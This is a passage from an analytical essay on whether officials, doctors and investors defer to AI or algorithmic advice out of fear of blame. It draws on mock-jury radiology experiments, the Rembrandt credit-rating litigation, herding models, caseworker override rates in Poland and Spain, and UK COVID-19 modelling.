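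The penalty for overriding the AI is 16.6 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to chance. The apparent protection from agreeing with it is only 6.3 points. With five versions and about 1,300 participants, at most about 270 people can have read each version of a case, so the margin of error on the 6.3-point difference is at least eight points either way. Agreeing with the AI may therefore have protected the radiologist somewhat or not at all.

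The experiment is also limited to missed problems. When an AI system flags a scan, the radiologist can wrongly dismiss a real bleed or wrongly act on a false alarm, which might mean withholding a drug that a stroke patient needs. Participants did not judge the second error, so the figures cannot be put into the inspector's formula. If jurors are lenient towards doctors who act on false alarms, radiologists are under strong pressure to follow every alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks that radiologists already have this incentive. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too serious, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. AI could therefore add to the defensive medicine that doctors already practise.

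Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half of participants found the radiologist liable, but this fell to a third among those told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are mistaken. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes errors.

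Error rates matter especially for rare diseases. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of routine breast screening where 1 per cent of the women have cancer. The test detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who do not, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged women have cancer. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged the scan may think the radiologist ignored a near-certain cancer. But a doctor who orders more tests after such a flag is not necessarily acting defensively, since a 9 per cent chance of cancer is a good reason to look further.

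### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In March 2026 the same group published an experiment in *Nature Health* on how a radiologist might reduce the penalty. It used the brain-bleed case again, with 282 participants. In both versions the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and found no bleeding either time. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient after a single reading and 52.9 per cent after a double reading.

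The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan twice may have removed the whole penalty for overriding the AI. Because the radiologist was just as wrong in both versions, participants seem to have cared about how carefully the radiologist reached the decision, and perhaps about whether the radiologist formed an opinion independently of the AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result also looked at the scan twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether double reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

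### What doctors expect

Doctors seem to expect something like the pattern in these experiments. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors in one American health system about hypothetical AI tools. One family doctor worried that an AI's suicide-risk flag would create some kind of liability if a doctor talked to the flagged patient and decided there was no immediate danger, but the patient then died by suicide. A psychiatrist thought that if a psychiatrist instead trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

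If both are right, doctors add to their risk when they override AI advice but don't reduce it by following the advice. That would still be enough to make doctors defer to AI defensively. But the interviews show only what doctors said about imaginary cases, and the jury experiments did not observe doctors. The argument that doctors defer to AI from fear of lawsuits depends on combining the experiments with older evidence that this fear changes how doctors treat patients in general.

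### Whether rejecting a better machine is negligent

If an AI system is more accurate than doctors, a court might decide that ignoring it is negligent in itself. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* also describes the concern that once AI becomes part of the standard of care, doctors may have to choose between relying on it and risking a lawsuit.

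Berz rejects this conclusion for English law. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Neither test depends on which choice has the better success rate. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question, and it may do poorly for patients with rare conditions or from minority groups. To prove negligence on this ground, a patient would have to show that the AI was better than their doctor in their case, which Berz thinks will rarely be possible.

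Berz accepts that doctors could have a duty to follow AI under certain conditions. The system would need regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England. It would also have to suit the patient, and the doctor would need to understand, in medical terms, why it made the recommendation. A doctor who did not follow the advice would then have to give a clinical reason, not just express unease. Following it would normally be reasonable, but a doctor could still be negligent for ignoring symptoms that contradicted it.

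On this account, doctors have no general duty to defer to an AI system, but following an approved one still gives them some protection. This makes it harder for a doctor to act on a strong hunch that the system is wrong, because experienced doctors cannot always put their doubts into words. Following the advice would be easier to defend, even when the hunch was sound.

### From juries to hearings and headlines

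Verdicts on doctors who used AI are scarce. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest take years, so researchers have had to rely on short written cases. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would also hear expert witnesses argue for and against taking the AI's advice. The German doctors were more like the people who decide such cases, but they all came from four university hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

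Officials are judged differently from doctors. Lawsuits mattered little to the public managers whom Artinger and colleagues surveyed, but a public hearing or a hostile headline can threaten an official's career even if no court awards damages. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, found that employees who felt insecure in their jobs were more likely to make defensive decisions.

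A hearing also has no equivalent of the standard of care. A jury must decide whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a doctor can win even after a patient has suffered terrible harm. Politicians and journalists can start from the harm and look for someone to blame. This may make officials more afraid of both wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it, but they won't necessarily defer more, because deference depends on which mistake attracts more blame.

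An official may also have fewer ways to defend an override than a doctor. A doctor who rejects AI advice can appeal to standard care, which exists independently of the AI. An inspector choosing between two care homes may have no comparable benchmark, so others may judge the decision against the recommendation itself. The inspector could record a view of both homes before seeing the recommendation, as the radiologist did with the scan. The *Nature Health* result suggests that this might make an honest override easier to defend, but the experiment tested only jurors' views of a doctor.

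## Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis

Credit ratings have long given investment managers an outside benchmark for their decisions. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, not a recommendation to buy that debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest agencies, uses a scale that runs down from AAA.

Regulators and clients turned credit ratings into something close to recommendations. Under American rules in force from 2002, a bank needed at least $1.60 of its own capital for every $100 it held in AAA mortgage securities, and $8 for every $100 in those rated BBB. Many investors also had written policies, called mandates, that let them hold only debt above a certain grade. Donaldson and Piacentino (2017), in *Contracting to Compete for Flows*, argue that fund managers write ratings into their contracts to attract clients' money, even though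 the result is inefficient for society. Under such rules, a manager had little to explain if she bought AAA debt, but had to say why she knew better than the agency if she turned it down.

Ratings also saved investors work. Nobody buying a bond backed by hundreds of mortgages could look into every borrower's house and income, as The New York Times pointed out in April 2008, so investors relied on the rating instead.

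### Being wrong in company

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that long-term investors attract the most criticism wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money. If such an investor succeeds, people think he was rash, and if he fails, they show him little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

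*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) turned this idea into a model of reputational herding, which means copying others' choices because being wrong with others damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or weak, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment, which is informative if the manager is able and noise if the manager is weak. Both managers care only about how able they look once everyone has seen the result.

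The model assumes that able managers tend to receive the same signal because they observe "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*). An unforeseeable event therefore misleads all of them at once. If two managers fail together, both may be able but unlucky, whereas a manager who fails where a colleague succeeded looks incompetent.

Suppose, in Moreno de Barreda's simplest version of the model, that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and that a weak manager's signal is a coin toss. Two able managers always get the same signal, and good and bad investments are equally common. The first manager gets a bad signal and declines to invest, but the second gets a good one. The signals cancel out, so the second manager thinks the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. The table gives the probability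 that she is able, as judged by an outsider who assumes she acts on her own signal.

| The second manager's choice | If she is right | If she is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Declines, like the first manager | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The figures for mistakes can be worked out from 400 hypothetical pairs of managers, 100 for each combination of able and weak. If the investment is bad, only the second manager is wrong in 75 pairs, and she is able in only 10 of them. If the investment is good, both managers are wrong in 65 pairs. The second manager is able in 30 of those, and both are able in 20 of those 30.

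So she copies the first manager, although her own signal favours investing. Once outsiders realise that she would have copied anyway, they learn nothing from her agreement and their estimate stays at 50 per cent. That is still better than the 33 per cent she could expect from investing alone. If outsiders went on judging lone investors by the first row of the table, she would invest only if extra private evidence made her about 92 per cent sure that the first manager was wrong. If she were between 50 and 92 per cent sure, she would copy a choice she thought was probably mistaken, like the care-home inspector who defers defensively.

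In this example, succeeding alone is still slightly better for her reputation than copying. But if able managers are right only 60 per cent of the time, a manager who succeeds alone looks 40 per cent likely to be able, and Keynes's remark is literally true.

If able managers made their mistakes independently, the second manager would look 62 per cent likely to be able if she was right and 29 per cent if she was wrong, whatever the first manager did. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that she may still copy the first manager. If 60 per cent of investments are good and the first manager invests, a second manager with a bad signal still thinks the investment is more likely good than bad. She invests too, because being right makes her look able.

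Ottaviani and Sørensen also distinguish reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people who care only about profit copy others who may know something they don't. The two can look identical from the outside. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* proposes a way to tell them apart, using stock analysts. Fear for one's reputation should lead to more copying when experts' information is highly correlated.

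### The councils that bought Rembrandt notes

Between November 2006 and June 2007, thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of Rembrandt notes, AAA-rated securities designed by the Dutch bank ABN Amro. The seller was Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that the councils had dealt with for years and that associations of councils had once owned. When the councils sued, Justice Jagot found in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012) that the rating and LGFS's involvement were both decisive in every council's decision to buy.

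The notes were a bet, lasting up to ten years, on the cost of insuring companies' debts against default. The bet could be up to fifteen times the size of investors' original stake, and the design called for increasing it towards that limit after losses. ABN Amro itself compared this to doubling one's bets in a casino. If the notes fell below 10 per cent of their starting value, the bet ended and investors lost nearly everything.

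S&P could rate the notes AAA only if they defaulted in fewer than 0.728 per cent of computer simulations. It assumed a market volatility of 15 per cent because ABN Amro had said that this was the historical average. The true average was about 28 per cent, as S&P could easily have worked out. S&P also assumed that unfavourable market conditions would last one year. If it had assumed two years, the notes would not have qualified for AAA. By the time it rated the notes that the councils bought, S&P had decided that its volatility figure was too low, but it treated those notes as a copy of an earlier version and ran no new simulations. A senior analyst wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

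During the financial crisis, the cost of insuring corporate debt rose and stayed high. S&P cut the notes' rating to BBB+ in February 2008. LGFS's investment policy did not allow it to hold notes with that rating, so it sold the roughly A$26 million it still held to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils kept their notes until they terminated in October 2008 and got back less than 10 per cent of their investment.

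Jagot held that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA, and made S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. She rejected the argument that the councils had also been negligent. In 2014 all three appeal judges agreed that S&P had breached a duty of care to investors, as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports. The main reason, according to CLMR's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, was that S&P knew investors would rely on its opinion. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the court as saying that council officers "could never have asked the right questions" about such investments.

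The courts therefore found it reasonable for the councils to rely on the rating, but mainly because the notes were too complicated for them to check. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to win. The councils also recovered money because S&P had been negligent. If S&P had rated the notes carefully and still been wrong, it would have owed the councils nothing for relying on its rating.

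LGFS had also relied on the rating. The court did not hold this against LGFS when the company claimed for the notes it had kept. But the rating did not excuse LGFS for misrepresenting the notes to the councils and failing to disclose a conflict of interest. An official who passes on an AI recommendation with her own assurances might be similarly exposed.

The case was about who should compensate the councils, not whether any council officer should lose their job. Jagot's summary records no penalty for any officer and no sign that the officers doubted the rating. The case is good evidence that following expert advice can protect an institution in court, but it is not an example of defensive deference.

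### Whether investors believed the ratings

In 2006 Moody's, S&P's main rival, gave its top grade, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion, more than thirty every working day. Of these, 83 per cent were later downgraded. The figures come from a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, as reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts 36,346 downgrades of Moody's-rated structured securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA.

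Trusting a AAA rating was less foolish than the downgrades suggest, because a downgrade isn't the same as a loss. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* describes research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee. Total losses by the end of 2013 came to about 6.5 per cent of the market's value before the crisis. AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, did well compared with other parts of the market.

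Investors may simply have believed the ratings, with fear of blame playing little part. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that he would not have taken any notice of a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities. Someone who does not examine an investment has no doubts about it to suppress, so this is closer to automation bias than to defensive deference. Some investors were also obliged to use ratings, according to the Commission's conclusions as reprinted by the finance blog Calculated Risk in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* (2011).

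Showing that fear of blame mattered would require evidence that managers bought securities whose AAA ratings they privately thought were wrong. In the Rembrandt case, the recorded doubts about the rating came mostly from inside S&P. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's employee, told the Commission that analysts there had lost their jobs for identifying risks and describing them accurately. Fear may therefore have distorted ratings before any investor saw them.

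The same uncertainty applies to banks' own risk models. The best known, value at risk, estimates the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99 per cent confidence, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show how much more, so the loss that day could be $11 million or $1 billion. Estimates based on a few calm years also tend to be too low. From the late 1990s regulators let large banks use such models to calculate how much capital they needed for trading, which gave the figures official standing.

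The Commission found that mathematical models had too often replaced judgment and that "risk management became risk justification". A trader could presumably defend a loss more easily if the position had been within the model's limits. The Commission still blamed financial leaders and public officials for ignoring warnings, and it rejected the idea that "computer models gone haywire" had caused the crisis.

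### Removing ratings from federal rules

Congress tried to reduce reliance on credit ratings in 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. From 2013, for example, national banks had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer had an adequate capacity to pay. They could still consult ratings but could not rely on them alone.

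Section 939A reduced reliance on credit ratings in federal regulation, but it did not apply to private mandates, many of which continued to use ratings. One possible explanation, from Donaldson and Piacentino's model, is that promising to follow ratings helps a fund attract clients, so a fund that drops the promise risks losing them to competitors. Making AI advice optional might have a similarly limited effect on officials if auditors still compared every decision with the system's recommendation.

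### How far the comparison with AI goes

A few companies make the most capable AI models, and many governments could end up using the same ones. If finance ministries in twenty countries rely on the same model's recession forecast and it is wrong, each can point out that the other nineteen made the same mistake. A ministry that rejected the forecast and was wrong could not use that defense. Shared epidemiological models created a similar situation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

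Local decisions are different. If the care-home inspector follows the AI system to the wrong home, no other office has made the same mistake about that home. She can cite the recommendation in her defence, but her reputation isn't protected by others having made the same mistake.

Ratings also involved a conflict of interest that AI advice need not involve. ABN Amro hired S&P to rate its notes and pressed the agency to accept favourable assumptions, whereas a person claiming welfare does not choose or pay for the system that assesses the claim. But ABN Amro also employed two former S&P staff, had a good idea of how S&P would model the notes, and worked out which inputs would produce a AAA rating. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had "gamed" the model. A company that learned how a tax authority's AI system selects firms for audit could game it in the same way without paying the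 system's maker. If many governments used the same system, the same method might work on all of them.

Officials may be able to check AI advice more easily than investors could check ratings. AAA debt should default so rarely that even an honest agency might need many years to discover that its standards were too loose. But if a system recommends thousands of inspections a month, its mistakes soon become visible, at least where inspectors also visit some of the places it ranked as safe. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong, so publishing a system's error rate might help officials defend a good-faith decision to override it. Forecasts of rare events such as financial crises would be about as hard to check as AAA ratings.

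## Caseworkers who must explain only their overrides

Fund managers had to explain themselves if they turned down AAA debt, but had little to explain if they bought it. Some government offices similarly require caseworkers to write down why they rejected a computer's recommendation, but not why they accepted one. If these caseworkers rarely override the system, they may be afraid of blame, but they may also be avoiding extra work or be reluctant to change something already in place.

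### Why disagreeing becomes an act

Without an AI system, the care-home inspector chooses whether to inspect home A or home B. Once the system recommends A, going to A lets the recommendation stand, and going to B overrides it. The recommendation has become a default, the outcome that follows unless someone steps in.

People often judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, a tendency known as omission bias. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who wants his rival to fall ill before a match and knows the rival is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In another, the rival orders it unprompted and the player says nothing. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse than the silence, although the player wanted the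 same result in both.

Ritov and Baron (1990) found the same tendency in people's own choices. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, they asked participants to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself be fatal. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed well under 10 in 10,000, so they preferred a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller one from acting.

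If supervisors judge as the tennis participants did, they will blame a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance, and an official who expects this has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation to avoid blame. But an official who feels as the vaccine participants did may hesitate to override even if nobody would find out.

The bias can also reverse. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that people react to a bad outcome by comparing it with the alternatives that come most easily to mind, which are usually the normal ones. An official who overrides a system that colleagues routinely follow can easily picture having followed it. But where good caseworkers are expected to correct the system, an official who let a bad recommendation through might feel worse than one who made a bad correction.

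### How an override comes to feel like a loss

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why an official might face a personal penalty for a wrong override. One is institutional, because overrides attract extra scrutiny when things go wrong. The other is psychological and comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommendation sets the reference point.

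Suppose the inspector counts either mistake as one unit of harm and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If she follows the recommendation, she stays at the reference point. If she overrides it and is right, she has done one unit better than the recommendation. If she overrides it and is wrong, she has done one unit worse, which feels like two. Let p again be her probability that the recommendation is wrong. She overrides it when

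p > 2(1 − p),

or when p is above two-thirds. She would behave in exactly the same way if she felt losses and gains equally but her superiors blamed wrong overrides twice as much as wrong acceptances. Between 50 and 67 per cent, she therefore follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong, and her decisions alone cannot reveal whether she is afraid of anyone.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when nobody can see the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a manager who rejects a good job applicant. The manager's superiors never learn how well that person would have worked, so the institutional penalty for rejecting the applicant against advice is small, whereas loss aversion doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

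A duty to explain every override discourages overriding in a third way, because the official must write the explanation even when the override is right. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a deterrent of this kind as an extension of their model. Suppose the inspector feels losses and gains equally and has no fear of blame, but writing the explanation bothers her as much as 0.2 units of harm. She then overrides only if p is above 60 per cent. If the explanation bothers her as much as a full unit, she has no reason to override even when she is certain that the recommendation is wrong. A penalty for wrong overrides never has that effect, however large it is, because an official who is certain of being right doesn't expect to be penalised.

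### Immigration cases in the UK

The UK's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The department described it to the information regulator, the ICO, as a set of business rules that recommend which immigration action officials might consider next. One aim was to save staff from searching for their next case.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) is based on documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Training materials refer to recommendations about deportation, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme under which EU citizens could stay in the UK after Brexit. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

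How much the explanation deters officials from overriding a recommendation depends on who reads it. If nobody does, officials lose only the time spent writing it. If managers review it, they can criticise the official's reasoning for every override, but when an official accepts a recommendation, they can examine only the result.

Privacy International worries that officials with large backlogs and demanding targets will rubber-stamp the recommendations. That is a reasonable inference from the procedure, but the group did not report how often officials reject recommendations or how long they spend on a case. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the systems that the UK is testing or using to handle immigration.

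### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, in 2014. A clerk interviewed each applicant and entered the answers into software, which assigned a profile that determined what help the person could receive. People in the third profile qualified for very little. A clerk who disagreed could change the profile but reportedly had to record a justification first.

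Clerks changed a profile in about 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), which Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz wrote for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Reported explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. Workload, fear of blame and automation bias may therefore all have influenced clerks in the same offices. The reported fear of repercussions supports the claim that some officials expect less blame if they follow a system, but it does not show how many profiles clerks left unchanged for that reason.

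The system ended in 2019 for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that only an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, could set the scope of the data the government collected.

### Domestic violence cases in Spain

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

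Because officers cannot lower the level, the 95 per cent includes every case where an officer thought it was too high. In the other 5 per cent, officers wanted more protection than the software recommended.

This makes fear of blame a poor explanation for the high acceptance rate. As with bail, newspapers are more likely to report the lenient mistake. In 2024 The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as being at low or negligible risk. If an officer raises the level unnecessarily, the police spend more on protection and few people outside the force notice. An officer who mainly wanted to avoid blame would raise the level often.

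Officers who rarely raise a risk score may trust the software or be too busy to question it. They may also know that their force cannot protect everyone at a higher risk level. Fear of blame could still explain their behaviour if they believed that a low score would shield them almost completely from blame after a killing, but neither figure measures that belief. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

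### What a low override rate can prove

In Poland, clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or about 6 in every 1,000. This rate does not show how often they deferred against their own judgment, because nobody recorded which profiles they thought were wrong. They may have disagreed with only those 6, or with 100, in which case they let 94 stand that they thought were wrong.

Clerks who met the applicants probably disagreed with the questionnaire in more than 6 cases out of 1,000. They may have acted on some of that disagreement without recording an override. A clerk who wants a different profile can rephrase a question or interpret an ambiguous answer generously so that the software produces it.

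The comparison between countries is no more informative, because the systems differed in accuracy, in what was at stake and in what an official could change. Spanish officers appear to have departed from their system nearly nine times as often as Polish clerks, even though they could do so in only one direction, but this doesn't show that Polish clerks were more timid. A recommendation evidently doesn't guarantee deference, since Kentucky's judges, who had to give only a few words of explanation, rejected roughly half of the recommendations to release defendants.

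### Experiments in which people ignored the score

Researchers can give every participant in an experiment a reason to doubt the advice, which they cannot do when they study administrative records. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

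The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table gives the share who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

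Most participants instead let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens treated the two kinds of score alike, but civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. The third experiment took place a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, partly guided by an algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance (6.9 against 8.8 per cent).

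These results are good evidence that people don't automatically believe a computer. Participants may even have trusted the score too little, since they had been told it was 95 per cent accurate and had no such figure for the personnel officer.

These results are much weaker evidence about blame. Nobody had to explain a decision, no supervisor would see it, and no real teacher would lose a job. The score wasn't a default either, because it appeared beside the written evaluation and participants had to pick a teacher whether or not they trusted the score. Participants who rejected the score could also cite the personnel officer's opinion, while an official who overrides a system on a hunch has no second document to cite.

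The second and third experiments also tested whether people use advice as an excuse for prejudice. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected participants of Dutch descent to follow the score more often in that case, especially if it came from an algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might make a biased decision look legitimate. Neither experiment found a larger effect for the algorithm than for human experts. Among the citizens, 12.3 per cent followed the score against the teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one, a difference that is only weakly significant. Among the civil servants the difference was reversed, at 5.0 against 8.3 per cent. They may have become more alert to discrimination after the scandal, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey by a panel linked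 to the government.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a task closer to participants' own work. In the study, 124 Dutch police officers responded to scenarios in which a mock AI system advised them how to close off the area around a crime. Some recommendations matched what the officers' professional experience would suggest, and others contradicted it. Officers trusted and followed the advice when it confirmed their own view. Giving reasons for a recommendation did not affect their trust.

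If officials mostly accept advice that matches what they already think, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect agreement rather than defensive deference. That would still make a system less useful for correcting officials' mistakes. However, the scenarios, like the school-board task, could not expose an officer to a real inquiry.

The school-board experiments are compatible with the low override rates in Poland and Spain. Every participant in the experiments faced a conflict between the score and other evidence, whereas the Polish and Spanish rates cover all cases, including those where the official saw no conflict. If Polish clerks had disagreed with the software in 0.65 per cent of cases and overridden it in nine out of ten of those, the override rate would have been almost exactly what Panoptykon reported.

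### A trial to separate the causes

A better test would take place in a working office. Researchers would ask officials for their own judgment of each case before they saw the recommendation, and would keep these answers from supervisors. They could then study only the cases where the recommendation differed from the official's judgment and the official had to choose between them.

The office would then randomly assign teams to different procedures. One group would keep the existing rules, under which officials explain their overrides and supervisors mainly review those cases. Each other group would follow the same rules with one change, as shown in the table.

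| Change to the procedure | Likely cause of deference if overrides increase |
|---|---|
| Supervisors review accepted and overridden cases equally often | Fear of blame |
| Officials can override without writing an explanation, but supervisors still see every override | The effort of explaining |
| The screen shows the recommendation but selects nothing in advance | The pull of the default |
| Officials get more time for each case | Workload |
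| Officials see how often the system is wrong | Misplaced trust |

The second change is the hardest to interpret because removing the explanation saves effort but might also reduce fear, since an explanation gives a supervisor something to criticise. Comparing officials who were certain that the system was wrong would help separate the two effects. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's model, such officials might still accept the recommendation to avoid the effort of explaining, but fear of being blamed for a mistake should not stop them from overriding it.

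Asking officials for a first judgment could itself change what they do. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed algorithmic advice less if they had made a provisional judgment before seeing it. The office would therefore need another group that kept the existing rules and gave no first judgment, so that it could measure how much the question alone increases overrides.

The trial would also have to be large. If officials override only 0.58 per cent of recommendations, each group would need about 4,000 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A national employment service could easily supply that many cases, but a small office could not.

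## Ministers and epidemiological models during COVID-19

The closest precedent for ministers facing AI advice is the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians with little scientific training had to act within days on the results of computer models they could not check. Researchers cannot test whether a prime minister who feared less blame would have decided differently, because a government decides only a few times whether to close the country's shops. They could run a trial on caseworkers in an employment office because the office handles thousands of similar cases.

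The fullest record comes from Britain, where the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025.

### How modelling reached ministers

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes how modelling results reached the prime minister, Boris Johnson. University teams, especially at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, ran the models. A committee called SPI-M-O compared their results and passed an agreed view to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which also drew on virologists, doctors and behavioural scientists. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE, then briefed Johnson.

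Ministers mostly received the scientists' consensus view. SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, and Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a single view tends to "channel policy decisions along a particular route". Reaching agreement could also take time. Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial's modelling, said in a 2023 statement to the Inquiry that his group first estimated the virus's fatality rate on 11 February 2020, but that SPI-M-O did not report an estimate until after 1 March. Hallett nevertheless thinks the consensus system worked well, because a prime minister given conflicting opinions would probably have asked which scientist to believe.

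SAGE's role was to advise ministers, and a submission defending it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) stresses that it left decisions to others. But the scientists did guess what ministers might accept. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to examine lockdowns in early March 2020 because it was not clear that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers who followed the modelling were therefore relying partly on the modellers' guesses about what ministers would accept.

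### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, such as the number of cases next week. A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, for example if the government closed schools next month. The difference matters for blame because events can prove a forecast wrong but often cannot test a scenario.

Suppose 100 people a day enter hospital with the virus, and the number doubles every week, so that without new restrictions it would reach 800 a day after three weeks. If ministers impose restrictions after one week and admissions level off at 200, the projection of 800 was still correct for a scenario without restrictions. But nobody can prove that admissions would have reached 800, so critics can call the projection scaremongering and ministers can say they prevented the rise. Bail decisions have the same problem, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant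 would have done if released.

The most alarming figures usually came from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) warned against treating such figures as a forecast and noted that SAGE did not choose which scenario the government planned for. Hallett found that ministers did not understand the difference between a scenario and a forecast, and that people often treated scenarios as predictions.

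### March 2020 and Report 9

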